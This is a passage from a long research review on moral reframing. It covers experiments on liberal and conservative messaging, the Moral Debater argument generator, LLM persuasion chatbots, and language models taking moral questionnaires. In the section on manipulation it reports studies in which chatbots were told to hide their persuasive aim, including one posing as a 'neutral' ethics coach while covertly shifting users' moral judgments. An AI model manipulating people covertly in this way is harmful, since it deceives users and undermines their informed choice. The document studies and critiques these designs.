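*Navigating ideological divides in digital spaces* (Gamez-Djokic, Mooijman and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, reports five online experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language*. Two concerned abortion, with 378 and 392 participants. People read a message from a local organization and rated how willing they would be to share it on their social media accounts. One version was framed in terms of rights, autonomy and harm to individuals, and the other in terms of the sanctity of the family,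 social order and spiritual purity. Liberals were less willing to share a message supporting abortion rights when it had the second framing. Conservatives were about equally willing to share a message opposing abortion with either framing.

The pattern was the same for immigration. Liberals were less willing to support a message against separating immigrant families when it used the language of authority and national integrity (1,468 participants). The framing of a message for stronger border control made little difference to conservatives (922 participants).

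Gamez-Djokic and colleagues think that liberals don't want to spread values they associate with their opponents. In a final experiment with 389 people, liberals who thought a message would promote conservative values were less willing to share it. This is a correlation, so they may have disliked the message before deciding that it would promote those values. In the immigration experiments, some participants imagined sharing the message publicly and others imagined endorsing it on an anonymous platform. The reluctance was only slightly stronger in public, which suggests that worry about what friends might think explains only a small part of it.

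The difference between liberals and conservatives may also depend on which messages were used. An argument for abortion rights based on spiritual purity is unusual, and liberals may have found it strange or unconvincing. Conservatives, however, often argue against abortion on the grounds that it harms individuals. A fairer comparison would use pairs of messages that supporters of each cause find equally natural. The participants also only said what they would do, although the researchers did analyze some Twitter data.

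People seem more willing to use a reframed argument directly on an opponent. When Feinberg and Willer showed 171 liberals both articles on same-sex marriage, 64 percent correctly said that the loyalty article would persuade conservatives more, and four-fifths of that group would have chosen to present it. The other fifth may have objected on principle. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla studied 249 American liberals and found that they supported using such messages when they believed the messages work, and opposed it when they had concerns about integrity.

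A rough calculation shows how reluctance to share can cancel out an advantage in persuasion:

people persuaded = supporters × share who post it × opponents reached per post × share of those persuaded

Suppose a campaign has 10,000 supporters and each post reaches 20 opponents. If 10 percent of supporters post the usual message, and it persuades 2 percent of the opponents who see it, the message persuades 10,000 × 0.10 × 20 × 0.02 = 400 people. A reframed message might persuade 3 percent, but if only 6 percent of supporters post it, the total falls to 360. The campaign could avoid this problem by buying advertisements or finding conservatives who already agree and are happy to post the reframed message.

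### A better match or a better argument?

The most serious problem with the reframing experiments is that changing the moral frame usually changes the reasons too. The purity article on health care linked uninsured people to disease, so even someone who cares nothing about purity would have a reason to support universal coverage, which is to avoid getting sick. The fairness article argued instead that coverage is a right. Similarly, avoiding the draft and discriminating against minorities are different accusations against Trump, and a conservative may believe one and not the other.

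Communication researchers distinguish emphasis framing, which draws attention to different aspects of an issue, from equivalence framing, which presents the same information in different ways. *Green and Good?* classifies moral framing as emphasis framing. A moral framing study can show that one combination of facts, reasons and moral words worked better than another, but not which part was responsible.

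The military experiment illustrates the difficulty. Liberals who read the fairness article were more likely to agree that the military reduces inequality, and this belief statistically accounted for part of their increased support. Feinberg and Willer interpret this as a match with liberal values, but these readers may have learned something new from the article's account of how the military helps disadvantaged people. The fairness article may also have been better than the one about loyalty and authority. Participants as a whole rated it 0.60 points more persuasive on a five-point scale, and conservatives leaned the same way, though by an amount that could be chance.

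Only the target group moved in these experiments, which is the best evidence that the matched arguments weren't simply better, since a better argument should persuade everyone. However, the other group often had little room to move. Liberals in the marriage experiment already averaged 4.54 out of 5, and in the official English experiment, people who valued fairness less were more supportive to begin with. An argument can also work better on one group without any moral match, for example because only that group hadn't heard it before. Feinberg and Willer checked this for the military article. Its novelty explained some of the effect by itself, but not once they accounted for the belief that the military promotes fairness.

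A stronger design would vary the facts and the moral wording separately. For the polluted river in the first section, it could use four messages:

| | Care wording | Purity wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sick children | It is cruel that the factory's waste made 12 children ill. | It is a desecration that the factory's waste made 12 children ill. |
| Dirty water | It is cruel that the factory's waste covered the river in scum. | It is a desecration that the factory's waste covered the river in scum. |

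Participants would fill in the MFQ a few weeks earlier, so that the messages couldn't influence their answers, and then read one message at random. For each set of facts, the researchers would calculate

matching effect = (*P* − *C* among people with high purity scores) − (*P* − *C* among people with low purity scores)

where *P* is average support after the purity wording and *C* is average support after the care wording. If "desecration" is simply a more powerful word than "cruel", it raises *P* for both groups and cancels out. If the facts about scum persuade more people than the facts about children, that shows up as a difference between the rows. Only a wording that works better on people who hold the matching value produces a positive matching effect.

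One set of four sentences wouldn't be enough, because "desecration" may sound odd alongside a mention of sick children, whatever the reader's values. The researchers would need dozens of issues and wordings, which language models can now help write. They should also include arguments for the factory, so that every group has some room to change its views. If purity wording persuades the same people both for and against the factory, their prior views on pollution can't explain the effect.

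Such a study would need about 12,500 people, divided evenly between the two wordings and between high and low purity scores, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a matching effect of 0.1 standard deviations. A study with 258 participants, like the health care experiment, would have the same chance only if the effect were about 0.7 standard deviations.

Even this design can't remove every difference in reasons. Calling pollution a desecration rather than an act of cruelty makes a different moral claim about the same facts, and for a reader who holds the river sacred, that claim is itself a reason to stop the factory.

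## Generating morally framed arguments

The reframing experiments relied on a small number of articles that psychologists wrote themselves. A program that could argue for any position from any foundation would let researchers test hundreds of messages and let campaigns send them. Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues (*The Moral Debater*, 2022) built such a program and tried its arguments on liberals and conservatives. Anyone can now get more fluent text by prompting a large language model, but the older system is still worth studying because its developers checked by hand which moral concerns appeared in the text, and the results don't entirely support their conclusions.

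### How the Moral Debater builds an argument

The Moral Debater extends Project Debater, an IBM system that assembles arguments out of sentences from news articles. The user chooses a topic, a side and one or more foundations, for example an argument against globalization based on loyalty, authority and purity. The program then works in five steps:

1. It searches 400 million news articles for sentences that mention the topic. It runs four queries, each of which retrieves 10,000 sentences. Some queries also require words that signal a cause or a sentiment, and one looks for words like "survey" and "research".
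2. A classifier tags each sentence with every foundation to which it gives a probability above 0.5.
3. The program drops sentences with no foundation and sentences with any foundation the user didn't ask for. A sentence tagged with both loyalty and care is therefore useless for the globalization argument.
4. Project Debater estimates how likely each remaining sentence is to contain a claim or a piece of evidence, and discards the unlikely ones.
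5. It keeps the sentences that support the chosen side, removes repetitions, groups the rest by theme and turns each theme into a paragraph, with small changes such as replacing names with pronouns.

The resulting argument against globalization is that it "undermines the importance of being a citizen of a particular country". The version based on care and fairness is that globalization harms indigenous people while multinational corporations profit.

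The program selects sentences instead of composing them, so it can produce an argument based on loyalty only if journalists have already published suitable sentences about loyalty and the topic. It can also select strange material, as when its argument for legalizing prostitution, based on loyalty, authority and purity, included a sentence about Mick Jagger wanting to legalize all drugs on the Isle of Man.

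### A classifier trained on automatic labels

The filter in step 3 depends on the classifier. Alshomary and colleagues wanted a classifier for arguments, but the only suitable hand-labeled collection had 220 texts, enough to test one but not to train it. They therefore produced labels automatically, a technique called distant supervision.

The researchers started with short Reddit arguments on eight topics. Another program had already marked the aspects each argument discussed, which in a debate about school uniforms might include respect and obedience. With a lexicon that links moral foundations to Wikipedia concepts, the researchers converted each aspect into a foundation, so a text about obedience would be labeled "authority". This gave them 230,000 labeled texts without anyone having to read them.

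Many of the labels were wrong. For example, the sentence "Abortion isn't murder because abortion is legal" got the label "care", although it appeals to the law. When two of the researchers checked 100 labels, both accepted 44, only one accepted 33, and both rejected 23.

The researchers fine-tuned BERT on these labels and tested it on the 220 hand-labeled arguments. The figures are averages over six training runs:

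| Foundation | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Fairness | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Loyalty | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Authority | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Purity | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

A similar model trained on the Twitter collection had an average F1 of 0.28, so the automatic labels helped. But human annotators judged that about four in five of the arguments the new classifier tagged as loyalty were not about loyalty. The filter also discards a usable loyalty sentence when the classifier wrongly tags it as care, and lets an unwanted sentence through when the classifier misses care.

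### Did the arguments have the intended morals?

Alshomary and colleagues generated arguments for and against ten controversial topics. For each side of each topic they made one version from care and fairness, one from loyalty, authority and purity, and one with no moral filter, 60 arguments in all. Two of the researchers then read all 60 and highlighted the passages that reflected a foundation. This is how the moral content was distributed:

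| Foundations requested | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty, authority, purity | 16% | 17% | 10% | 47% | 9% |
| Care, fairness | 17% | 36% | 6% | 35% | 6% |
| None (uncontrolled) | 11% | 21% | 4% | 54% | 10% |

Only the instruction to use care and fairness clearly changed the mix of foundations. It raised their combined share from 32 percent in the uncontrolled arguments to 53 percent, although authority was still almost as common as fairness. Asking for loyalty, authority and purity had no effect on their combined share, which was 68 percent in the uncontrolled arguments and 66 percent with the instruction, although it produced a little more loyalty and a little less authority. The paper concludes that the control worked because it compares the first two rows, where these three foundations make up 66 and 47 percent of the arguments.

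The source material probably explains this. News reports on public controversies often mention courts, laws and governments, so an argument built from them will contain many references to authority by default. The uncontrolled argument for affirmative action cites the same Supreme Court case as the argument meant to appeal to loyalty, authority and purity.

### What six readers preferred

For the audience test, the researchers used the freelance platform Upwork to recruit Americans with experience in writing and editing. They chose three solid liberals and three core conservatives using a political quiz from the Pew Research Center. Each of the six read three versions of the argument for each side of every topic and ranked them by effectiveness. Readers who already agreed with the argument's position judged how well each version strengthened their view, and the others judged how well it challenged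 theirs.

The table shows the average ranks, where 1 is best. Someone who ranked at random would give each version an average of 2.

| | Care and fairness | Uncontrolled | Loyalty, authority and purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 1.80 | 2.03 | 2.17 |
| Conservatives | 1.63 | 2.13 | 2.23 |
| All six | 1.72 | 2.08 | 2.20 |

Alshomary and colleagues conclude that moral framing tends to make arguments more effective, particularly when the arguments challenge the reader's views. They also report that conservatives were more susceptible to moral framing than liberals were, and that arguments from loyalty, authority and purity became more relevant to conservatives when their views were challenged.

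The rankings support only part of this. The arguments from loyalty, authority and purity ranked last, behind those with no moral filter, so moral framing in general did not help. Conservatives ranked a morally framed argument first 75 percent of the time and liberals 63 percent, but two of the three versions were morally framed, so random ranking would give 67 percent. The claim about challenged conservatives is based on an average rank of 2.19 for the arguments from loyalty, authority and purity and 2.22 for those with no moral filter. Each average comes from 36 rankings, so the totals must have been 79 and 80, only one point apart.

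The evidence for a preference for care and fairness is stronger. Arguments based on them ranked an average of 0.36 places ahead of the uncontrolled version, with a 95 percent interval from 0.17 to 0.57, but six people produced all 120 rankings. More rankings from the same six would give a more precise estimate of their preferences, but little information about other liberals and conservatives. If we count people instead of rankings, even a unanimous preference among three conservatives would be weak evidence, because three coin flips all land the same way a quarter of the time. Six coin flips do so only 3 percent of the time, so a study of this size could at best support a claim about readers in general, not about how conservatives differ from liberals.

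The six readers didn't agree much either. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if everyone gives the same rankings. It was 0.29 for all six, 0.35 for the liberals and 0.51 for the conservatives, which they interpret as greater agreement among people with similar politics. But W tends to be higher in smaller groups. For *m* people who rank at random, it averages 1/*m*, or 0.33 for three people and 0.17 for six. We can correct for this by converting W into the average correlation between two people's rankings:

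average correlation = (*m* × W − 1) / (*m* − 1)

This gives 0.15 for the whole group, 0.27 for the conservatives and 0.03 for the liberals, whose rankings agreed barely more than random rankings would.

The quality of the texts may also have affected the rankings. The two researchers who had rated the 60 texts gave those based on loyalty, authority and purity 3.8 out of 5 for argumentativeness, and those based on care and fairness 4.2. The developers acknowledge the small sample and call their results preliminary.

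The study suggests that anyone matching arguments to audiences can use care and fairness to appeal to conservatives too, in line with Jansson and Strimling's results. It does not show that conservatives are unmoved by loyalty or purity, because the arguments meant to test this had about the same mix of moral foundations as the uncontrolled ones. Loyalty and purity together made up less than a fifth of that mix.

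### Asking a language model for a moral frame

A language model can write a moral argument without a store of published sentences. In the polluted river example, a researcher could ask it for 150 words arguing that the factory must stop dumping waste. The prompt would define loyalty, require each reason to concern what people owe to their town, and forbid other moral appeals, such as pointing to sick children. The last instruction serves the same purpose as the Moral Debater's filter.

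To tailor an argument to a particular person, the model also needs information about that person's values. It can get this from a questionnaire or try to learn it during a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used the second approach in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In their moral reframing prompt, they instruct the model to first explore the user's fundamental values, look for words that indicate moral foundations, and then show how the position upholds those values.

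Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations have another option. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that each foundation corresponds to a direction in the long list of numbers that represents the text inside the model. Researchers can push the model toward a foundation by adding a multiple of that direction while it writes:

new internal state = old internal state + strength × direction

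Such interventions predictably changed the models' moral behavior. This could be useful when a prompt has no effect, but a change in behavior is not evidence that the resulting arguments persuade anyone.

Language models can often write in the moral frame they are asked for. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models* (2025), researchers asked several models for short texts that evoke a "strict father" or a "nurturing parent", two family images used to describe conservative and liberal morality. The models could write original stories or choose passages from the Bible or science fiction. Human annotators found that the models were generally very good at evoking the frames, though some were better than others. About a third of the passages from the Bible and science fiction evoked the right frame but contained invented details, so their accuracy has to be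 checked separately.

Miwa, Yamakawa and colleagues (2025), in *Communication experiment with moral-based chatbot*, had people in Japan discuss the abolition of nuclear weapons with one of two chatbots. One argued from individual rights and welfare, the other from group cohesion and social order. The chatbots conveyed their intended moral foundations, and participants' opinions changed significantly. The chatbot that emphasized individuals made a better impression. The topic may partly explain this, since the suffering of victims is an obvious argument against nuclear weapons.

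### A chatbot that kept returning to fairness

Getting a model to adapt its framing to each person is harder. Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* They gave 2,877 Americans the MFQ, then randomly assigned half to a conversation of about six exchanges in which GPT-4o argued for transgender rights, and the other half to no conversation. For each conversation, the model received the person's moral profile and instructions to use it.

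The researchers had a different company's model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, score how much each conversation emphasized each foundation. Fairness scored highest in roughly nine out of ten conversations. In 36 percent of conversations, the chatbot's two most prominent foundations were the two that the person valued most. In 48 percent only one matched, and in 16 percent neither did.

Even the 36 percent is weak evidence of tailoring, because a chatbot that ignored the questionnaire and always talked about care and fairness would still match everyone who valued those two most. A better test is how much the emphasis changed with people's scores. With the other scores held constant, someone with the highest possible purity score got about 7 percentage points more emphasis on purity than someone with the lowest. The difference was 6 points for loyalty and 8 for authority, but 24 for care and 26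 for fairness. The model did adapt to people's scores, but mainly in how much it emphasized care and fairness, which it already favored.

Crabtree and colleagues suggest that the topic or the model's safety training may favor care and fairness. Transgender rights are usually debated in terms of equal treatment, so a model asked for a purity argument has less to draw on.

The conversations changed attitudes at first. People who had talked to the chatbot rated their feelings toward transgender people 4 to 5 points warmer on a 100-point scale, and were more willing to take actions such as signing a petition. A week later, the differences were smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero after the researchers adjusted for dropouts. Even the immediate result is somewhat uncertain, because 12 percent of the chatbot group left before the end of the first survey, compared with 1.5 percent of the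 others. If the people who disliked the conversation were the ones who left, the remaining participants would look more persuaded than the full group was.

It is also unclear whether moral matching contributed to the effect. Everyone in the treatment group got a chatbot that was meant to match their morals, and nobody got one with generic arguments. Within that group, people whose top two foundations matched the chatbot's ended up 4.8 points warmer than people with no match, after adjusting for their earlier feelings, politics and other traits. But the participants helped steer the conversation. Someone who is already being persuaded might reply that everybody deserves equal treatment, which prompts the chatbot to talk about fairness. The match would then be partly a result of persuasion rather than its cause.

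### Moral reframing against other strategies

Hackenburg and colleagues made the missing comparison in a much larger study. They had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and randomly varied the strategy in the model's prompt. A basic prompt, which only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group. A prompt that told the model to provide facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6 points, the most of the eight strategies. The moral reframing prompt did significantly worse than the basic one.

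The number of factual claims in a conversation seems to explain much of this. Strategies that led models to make more checkable claims also persuaded people more, by about 0.3 percentage points per claim. In the Moral Debater study, the six readers said that knowledge affected their judgments more than views did, and most preferred arguments that were new to them. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, an older set of experiments, found that machine-written messages were about as persuasive as those written by ordinary people, and that their effect was associated with readers' impression that they used facts and logical reasoning.

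This is a serious problem for the idea that moral reframing makes language models especially persuasive, but it doesn't show that moral matching has no effect. The reframing prompt told the model to start by asking about values, which left less time for arguments in conversations that averaged only seven turns. The model could also have misjudged what the person valued. To isolate the effect of matching, researchers would again have to compare matched and mismatched arguments that contain the same facts.

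Other kinds of tailoring have not added much either. Giving the models information about each person, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it, increased persuasion by only 0.4 percentage points on average. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate experiment with 4,955 people, in which GPT-4 imitated the language and beliefs of American political parties. Overall, the messages it wrote in these roles were no more persuasive than those it wrote without a role.

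All of these experiments used models well behind those of late 2026. A newer model might follow a purity instruction more faithfully or work out a person's values in fewer turns. It could also supply better facts, so any advantage might not come from moral reframing.

### When one classifier selects and grades the text

The classifier that selected a system's sentences can't be used to test whether the system produces loyalty arguments, because it would repeat its own mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 sentences express loyalty and that a classifier has the Moral Debater's precision and recall for loyalty, 0.21 and 0.54. It would tag about 257 sentences, only 54 of them correctly. If a program built a text from the tagged sentences, the same classifier would label every one as loyalty, while readers would find loyalty in about one in five.

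The same thing happens when a language model writes 50 drafts and a program keeps the one with the highest purity score. That draft may express purity most clearly, or it may be the one that the classifier overrates most. The more drafts there are, the more likely it is that one of them gets a high score by mistake.

Alshomary and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the arguments themselves, which showed that one of their two instructions barely worked. They also had the uncontrolled arguments for comparison, without which 66 percent loyalty, authority and purity would have looked like success. It would have been better still to use readers who had not built the system and did not know which foundations each text was supposed to express.

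Crabtree and colleagues partly addressed this problem by using a different model as the judge. They repeated their analysis with a third model and got nearly identical results. This rules out an error specific to Gemini, but models trained on similar text may share the same errors. If they all tend to label any mention of rights as fairness, they will agree but mislabel a passage that appeals to human dignity as sacred. Having people label even a few hundred of the exchanges would show how often this happens.

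Language models are also unreliable at predicting how an audience will react. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) used a model to rewrite opinion headlines from the left-leaning channel MSNBC to make them more acceptable to people on the other side. The researchers tested the headlines on real readers and on simulated ones, with one simulated participant for each person. The rewriting made real readers more receptive, but by less than the simulations predicted.

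### Moral words and moral reasons

Counting moral words is the weakest check on a generated argument. *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems* (2025), which presents a large collection of persuasive attacks written by language models, measures their "moral resonance" by the share of virtue words from a moral foundations dictionary. But resonance is an audience's response, which a word count can't detect.

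*Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) shows how misleading such a count can be. It describes a system that exchanges messages in economic games, including a game in which a seller tries to persuade a buyer. A lexicon labeled 2,125 of the messages as care, mostly because of the words "protect", "safe", "secure" and "risk". But in half of these messages, the seller honestly advised the buyer not to buy, sometimes describing this as "protecting your capital". When buyers took this advice, the analysis counted it as a failure to persuade, which made care look like a poor strategy. Without the words that sound like warnings, only 14 of the 2,125 messages would still have the care label. The researchers noticed the problem and analyzed the sales pitches separately.

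A moral word in a text is not yet a moral reason. Compare two arguments about the river:

- "Out of loyalty to our community, we must act, because the chemicals in the water exceed the safe limit."
- "The factory's owners promised our grandparents they would keep this river clean, and they broke their word to the town."

The first argument contains the words "loyalty" and "community", but the reason it gives is a health risk. The second uses neither word but gives a reason that would matter to someone who cares about loyalty. A word count would rank the first higher, and so might a language model that has learned to score well on word counts.

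The Moral Debater's argument for legalizing prostitution has the same defect. The version meant to appeal to loyalty, authority and purity calls prostitution "a victimless crime, thus the government should not prohibit this practice". The classifier may have accepted this sentence because it mentions crime and government, but it argues against government authority. Other sentences merely report that prostitution is legal in the Netherlands or Switzerland, and respect for authority gives an American no particular reason to care about those countries' laws.

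Even a genuine appeal to a foundation can fail if the audience doesn't accept its basis. In Crabtree and colleagues' example of a conversation based on authority, the chatbot cites the American Medical Association and the World Health Organization. Someone who scores high on authority in the MFQ may be thinking of parents, police officers and religious leaders, and may distrust both organizations. The questionnaire measures how much authority matters to people, but not whose authority they recognize. A better prompt would include that information, and a better test would ask members of the intended audience whether they accept the reason before measuring whether it changed their minds.

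Reframing can also introduce new factual claims, as it did in the reframing experiments. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, the researchers produced a second set of headlines by having the model reframe the originals more deeply. In 38 percent of their judgments, raters said that the new headline made a different factual claim from the original.

### Is this manipulation?

A system that can identify people's moral values can appeal to them to argue for almost any position. The Moral Debater generated arguments both for and against each of its ten topics using the same moral foundations. Human campaigners also adapt their arguments to their audience, but they can't talk to a million people at once, and they usually believe in the conclusion they argue for.

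Alshomary and colleagues accept that generating arguments to convince people could be seen as an attempt to manipulate them, and that using knowledge of someone's morals is sensitive. They reply in part that a system that aims to convince people should be open about it and tell them how it uses information about them. They also say their long-term goal is to help two sides that disagree reach agreement more easily by giving them a wider range of arguments, covering the morals of both, rather than to use people's morals to convince them.

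Disclosure would answer much of the objection, but many persuasion experiments conceal the attempt to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their models not to tell participants that they were trying to persuade them, and explained this only afterward. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used a chatbot whose instructions described it as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" but also directed it to push people's moral judgments in a particular direction without revealing which. The judgments were still different two weeks later, and participants remained unaware of what the chatbot had been trying to do.

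These studies show that hidden persuasion can work, but they leave open whether it needs to be hidden. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of the participants, before the conversation, that the chatbot has their questionnaire answers and will use them to try to change their minds. If the chatbot persuades both halves equally, concealment adds nothing and there is no practical excuse for it. If disclosure greatly weakens the effect, campaigns would have a strong incentive to conceal this use of personal data, and their voluntary promises to disclose it would be hard to trust.

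Disclosing that a chatbot is meant to persuade also doesn't make its arguments true. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. Even people who know the chatbot's purpose can't easily check 25 claims in a nine-minute conversation.

The hope of bringing people together has some indirect support. In an experiment with 838 people, *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* compared AI conversations about immigration with human persuaders and a static text. All three moved people toward moderate positions, with no significant difference between them. Only the AI conversations increased perceived moral similarity, a measure related to hostility between political groups. But these conversations were designed to moderate people's views, whereas the Moral Debater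 argues for one side.

The Moral Debater's user study did not test this hope, because participants individually judged which one-sided argument was most effective, and the study never brought together two people who disagreed. A direct test would pair opponents on an issue such as gun control and give some pairs arguments for both positions, drawn from the morals of both people. Other pairs would get equally informative arguments without the moral selection. The researchers would then measure whether opponents could state each other's reasons fairly and whether they could agree on a compromise. If the moral selection helped with either, that would support the developers' intended use, though a campaign could still use the same program to persuade only one side.

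## Language models answering moral questionnaires in place of people

Language models can also serve as study participants. In the headline study in the previous section, simulated readers stood in for real ones and were too easily persuaded. Researchers have given models the MFQ, its successor and short moral stories, and compared the answers with those of human samples. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Psychometrics* that this might work because the texts models learn from contain traces of the values of their many human authors.

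Some researchers only want to describe the values that a chatbot's answers express. Others hope to use chatbots in place of people in surveys and experiments, which would be much cheaper. The second use requires far more of the model, because it has to reproduce how people's answers differ as well as what they say on average.

### How a model takes the questionnaire

Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, tested several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, all long obsolete. They put each MFQ question to the model separately, 50 times, with instructions to answer from 0 to 5. The most frequent answer to each question counted as the model's answer, and the usual scoring key turned these answers into five foundation scores. The researchers then compared each model with groups of Americans, South Koreans and anonymous internet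 users, divided by politics:

distance = sum over the five foundations of |model's score − group's average score|

Without any political instructions, most of the models gave answers closest to those of a conservative group. PaLM, for instance, was closest to conservative Koreans. The exception was a later version of GPT-3, probably trained with human feedback, which was closest to moderate Koreans.

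This may be weak evidence of the models' politics. Suppose that liberals average 4 for care and fairness, 2 for loyalty and authority and 1 for purity, while conservatives average 3 for everything. A model that answers "3" to every question has a distance of 0 from the conservatives and 6 from the liberals. Real conservatives also rate the five foundations more evenly than liberals do, so any model that tends to rate everything similarly will look conservative. The MFQ's question about being good at math could help detect this, since a model that rates math skills as morally relevant probably isn't responding to the questions' content.

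### Moral mimicry

A model's answers also depend on the identity the prompt assigns it. In *Moral Mimicry*, Simmons (2022) asked models to answer as a liberal or a conservative and explain why an action was moral or immoral. Each of the 3,000 scenarios, taken from two existing collections, appeared in four prompts, one for each combination of political identity and verdict. Simmons counted the moral words in the answers with the MFD, MFD 2.0 and eMFD, and calculated each foundation's share of the total.

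If the models followed the theory, the liberal answers would contain a larger share of care and fairness words, and the conservative answers a larger share of loyalty, authority and purity words. Across four models, three lexicons and five foundations, the difference went in the predicted direction in 49 of 60 comparisons, a pattern Simmons called moral mimicry. The other 11 differences were all smaller than one percentage point.

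The 60 comparisons are not independent, because the five shares always add up to 100 percent. If a model uses a larger share of care words as a liberal, the share of some other foundation has to fall. Still, a pattern this regular is unlikely to be chance.

Frimer's large replication found only very small differences between the moral language of real liberals and conservatives. A model that produces the textbook pattern may therefore be mimicking how people describe the two groups more than how the groups write.

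### Twenty-one models and 116 vignettes

Most MFQ items are about principles, while the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which Nguyen and colleagues used to test Mformer, describe specific cases. In one, a student copies a classmate's answers in an exam (fairness), and in another, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year (loyalty). Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models from six companies rate 116 vignettes from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans.

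For most models, Kirgis scored each vignette by averaging ten answers. Where a company revealed the probability of each possible answer, Kirgis used those probabilities to calculate the average instead. For example, if a model gives "3" a probability of 0.7, "2" a probability of 0.2 and "4" a probability of 0.1, the score is 3 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.9.

The models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as the Americans did. But on average, they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less harshly. The gap was largest for loyalty, especially among OpenAI's models. For almost every company, larger and newer models were further from the human average.

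This looks like the opposite of what Abdulhai and colleagues found, but they used different models and a different test, and either could explain the difference. Kirgis suggests that the loyalty result may be about honesty. Companies train their models to be honest, and the employee who admits that his company had a bad year is disloyal but truthful. Vignettes in which loyalty and honesty don't conflict would test this.

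Kirgis shows how far models are from the average American but not how far most Americans are from that average, so it is also hard to judge whether the newest models are unusually far from it. Simmons made this kind of comparison in a separate test of moral word use and found that the model differed more from the human consensus than individual people typically did.

### Why a matching average is not enough

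Even a model that matched the average perfectly could be a poor substitute for a sample of people. If half of a town rates purity at 1 and the other half at 5, a model that always answers 3 matches the average but not the answer of any resident. A researcher who tested a purity argument on that model would miss both the people the argument might persuade and those it might annoy.

*Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* (Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,000 sets of GPT-3.5 answers to the MFQ-2 with the answers Atari and colleagues had collected from 3,902 people in 19 nations. The variance of the model's answers was 43 to 121 times smaller than that of the people's answers, depending on the foundation, even though the researchers had chosen the settings that produce the most varied answers. Variance is a squared measure, so the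 typical distance from the average was about 7 to 11 times smaller.

People from 19 nations will differ more than people from one. But the researchers also gave GPT-3.5 other questionnaires, including one on personality, and found that its answers varied less than even those of people with the same politics.

The way a model chooses its answers explains much of this. It calculates a number *z* for each possible answer and converts these numbers into probabilities:

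probability of answer *i* = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / (sum of e^(*z*/*T*) over all answers)

*T* is the temperature, a setting the user controls. Suppose that *z* is 5 for the answer "4", 2 for "3" and 1 for "5". At a temperature of 1, the model answers "4" about 94 percent of the time. At a temperature of 2, this falls to about 74 percent. The answers become more varied, but the sample contains no new opinions. Abdurahman and colleagues compare repeating the prompt to repeatedly asking one participant the same question. They also think that models answer moral questions as if each had a correct answer, citing Park, Schoenegger and Zhu's *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (2024).

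The correlations among GPT-3.5's six MFQ-2 scores also differed substantially from those among people's scores. People who value loyalty, for example, are also likely to value authority. The difference isn't surprising if the variation between runs is mostly random. A religious upbringing or military career can raise both scores in a person, but random variation that raises a run's loyalty score wouldn't tend to raise its authority score too.

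Assigning a persona to each run is an obvious way to make the answers vary more. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that personas can shift MFQ scores a lot. One persona raised authority and purity, another raised loyalty and fairness, and a third lowered most foundations. Researchers could use enough personas to match the human variance exactly, but they would still need answers from real people who fit the descriptions to show that each persona gets the right scores.

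### Principles and cases

Someone can endorse a principle in a questionnaire and not follow it when judging a particular case. Nunes and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, tested whether GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 do this, using the MFQ and the vignettes. (They could not get valid answers from Gemini Pro or Llama 2.) They found significant gaps between the abstract principles the models endorsed and the judgments the models made about concrete cases.

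"Hypocrisy" may be too strong a word when a model's questionnaire answers fail to predict its judgments. This can happen because the judgments don't follow the model's stated principles, but also because its answers barely vary. If a model rates care as extremely important every time and judges cruelty to be wrong every time, its answers and judgments agree perfectly, but the answers can't predict differences in the judgments because neither varies. A better test would change how highly the model rates care, for example with a persona, and check whether its judgments of cruelty change too.

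GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 are all far behind the models of late 2026, and the later studies don't show whether either problem remains. Kirgis tested models up to 2025 but compared their averages, which could move toward or away from the human average without the answers becoming more varied. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of this kind of testing, still warned that the results do not necessarily imply stable moral beliefs. Anyone who wants to use a current model in place of human participants should first repeat both tests on it, which would be cheap.

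### Foundations inside the model

A questionnaire shows only a model's answers, so it can't distinguish a model that has organized moral concepts from one that repeats familiar phrases. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* looked for the foundations in the internal calculations of 14 openly available models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other half were the same models after further training to follow instructions.

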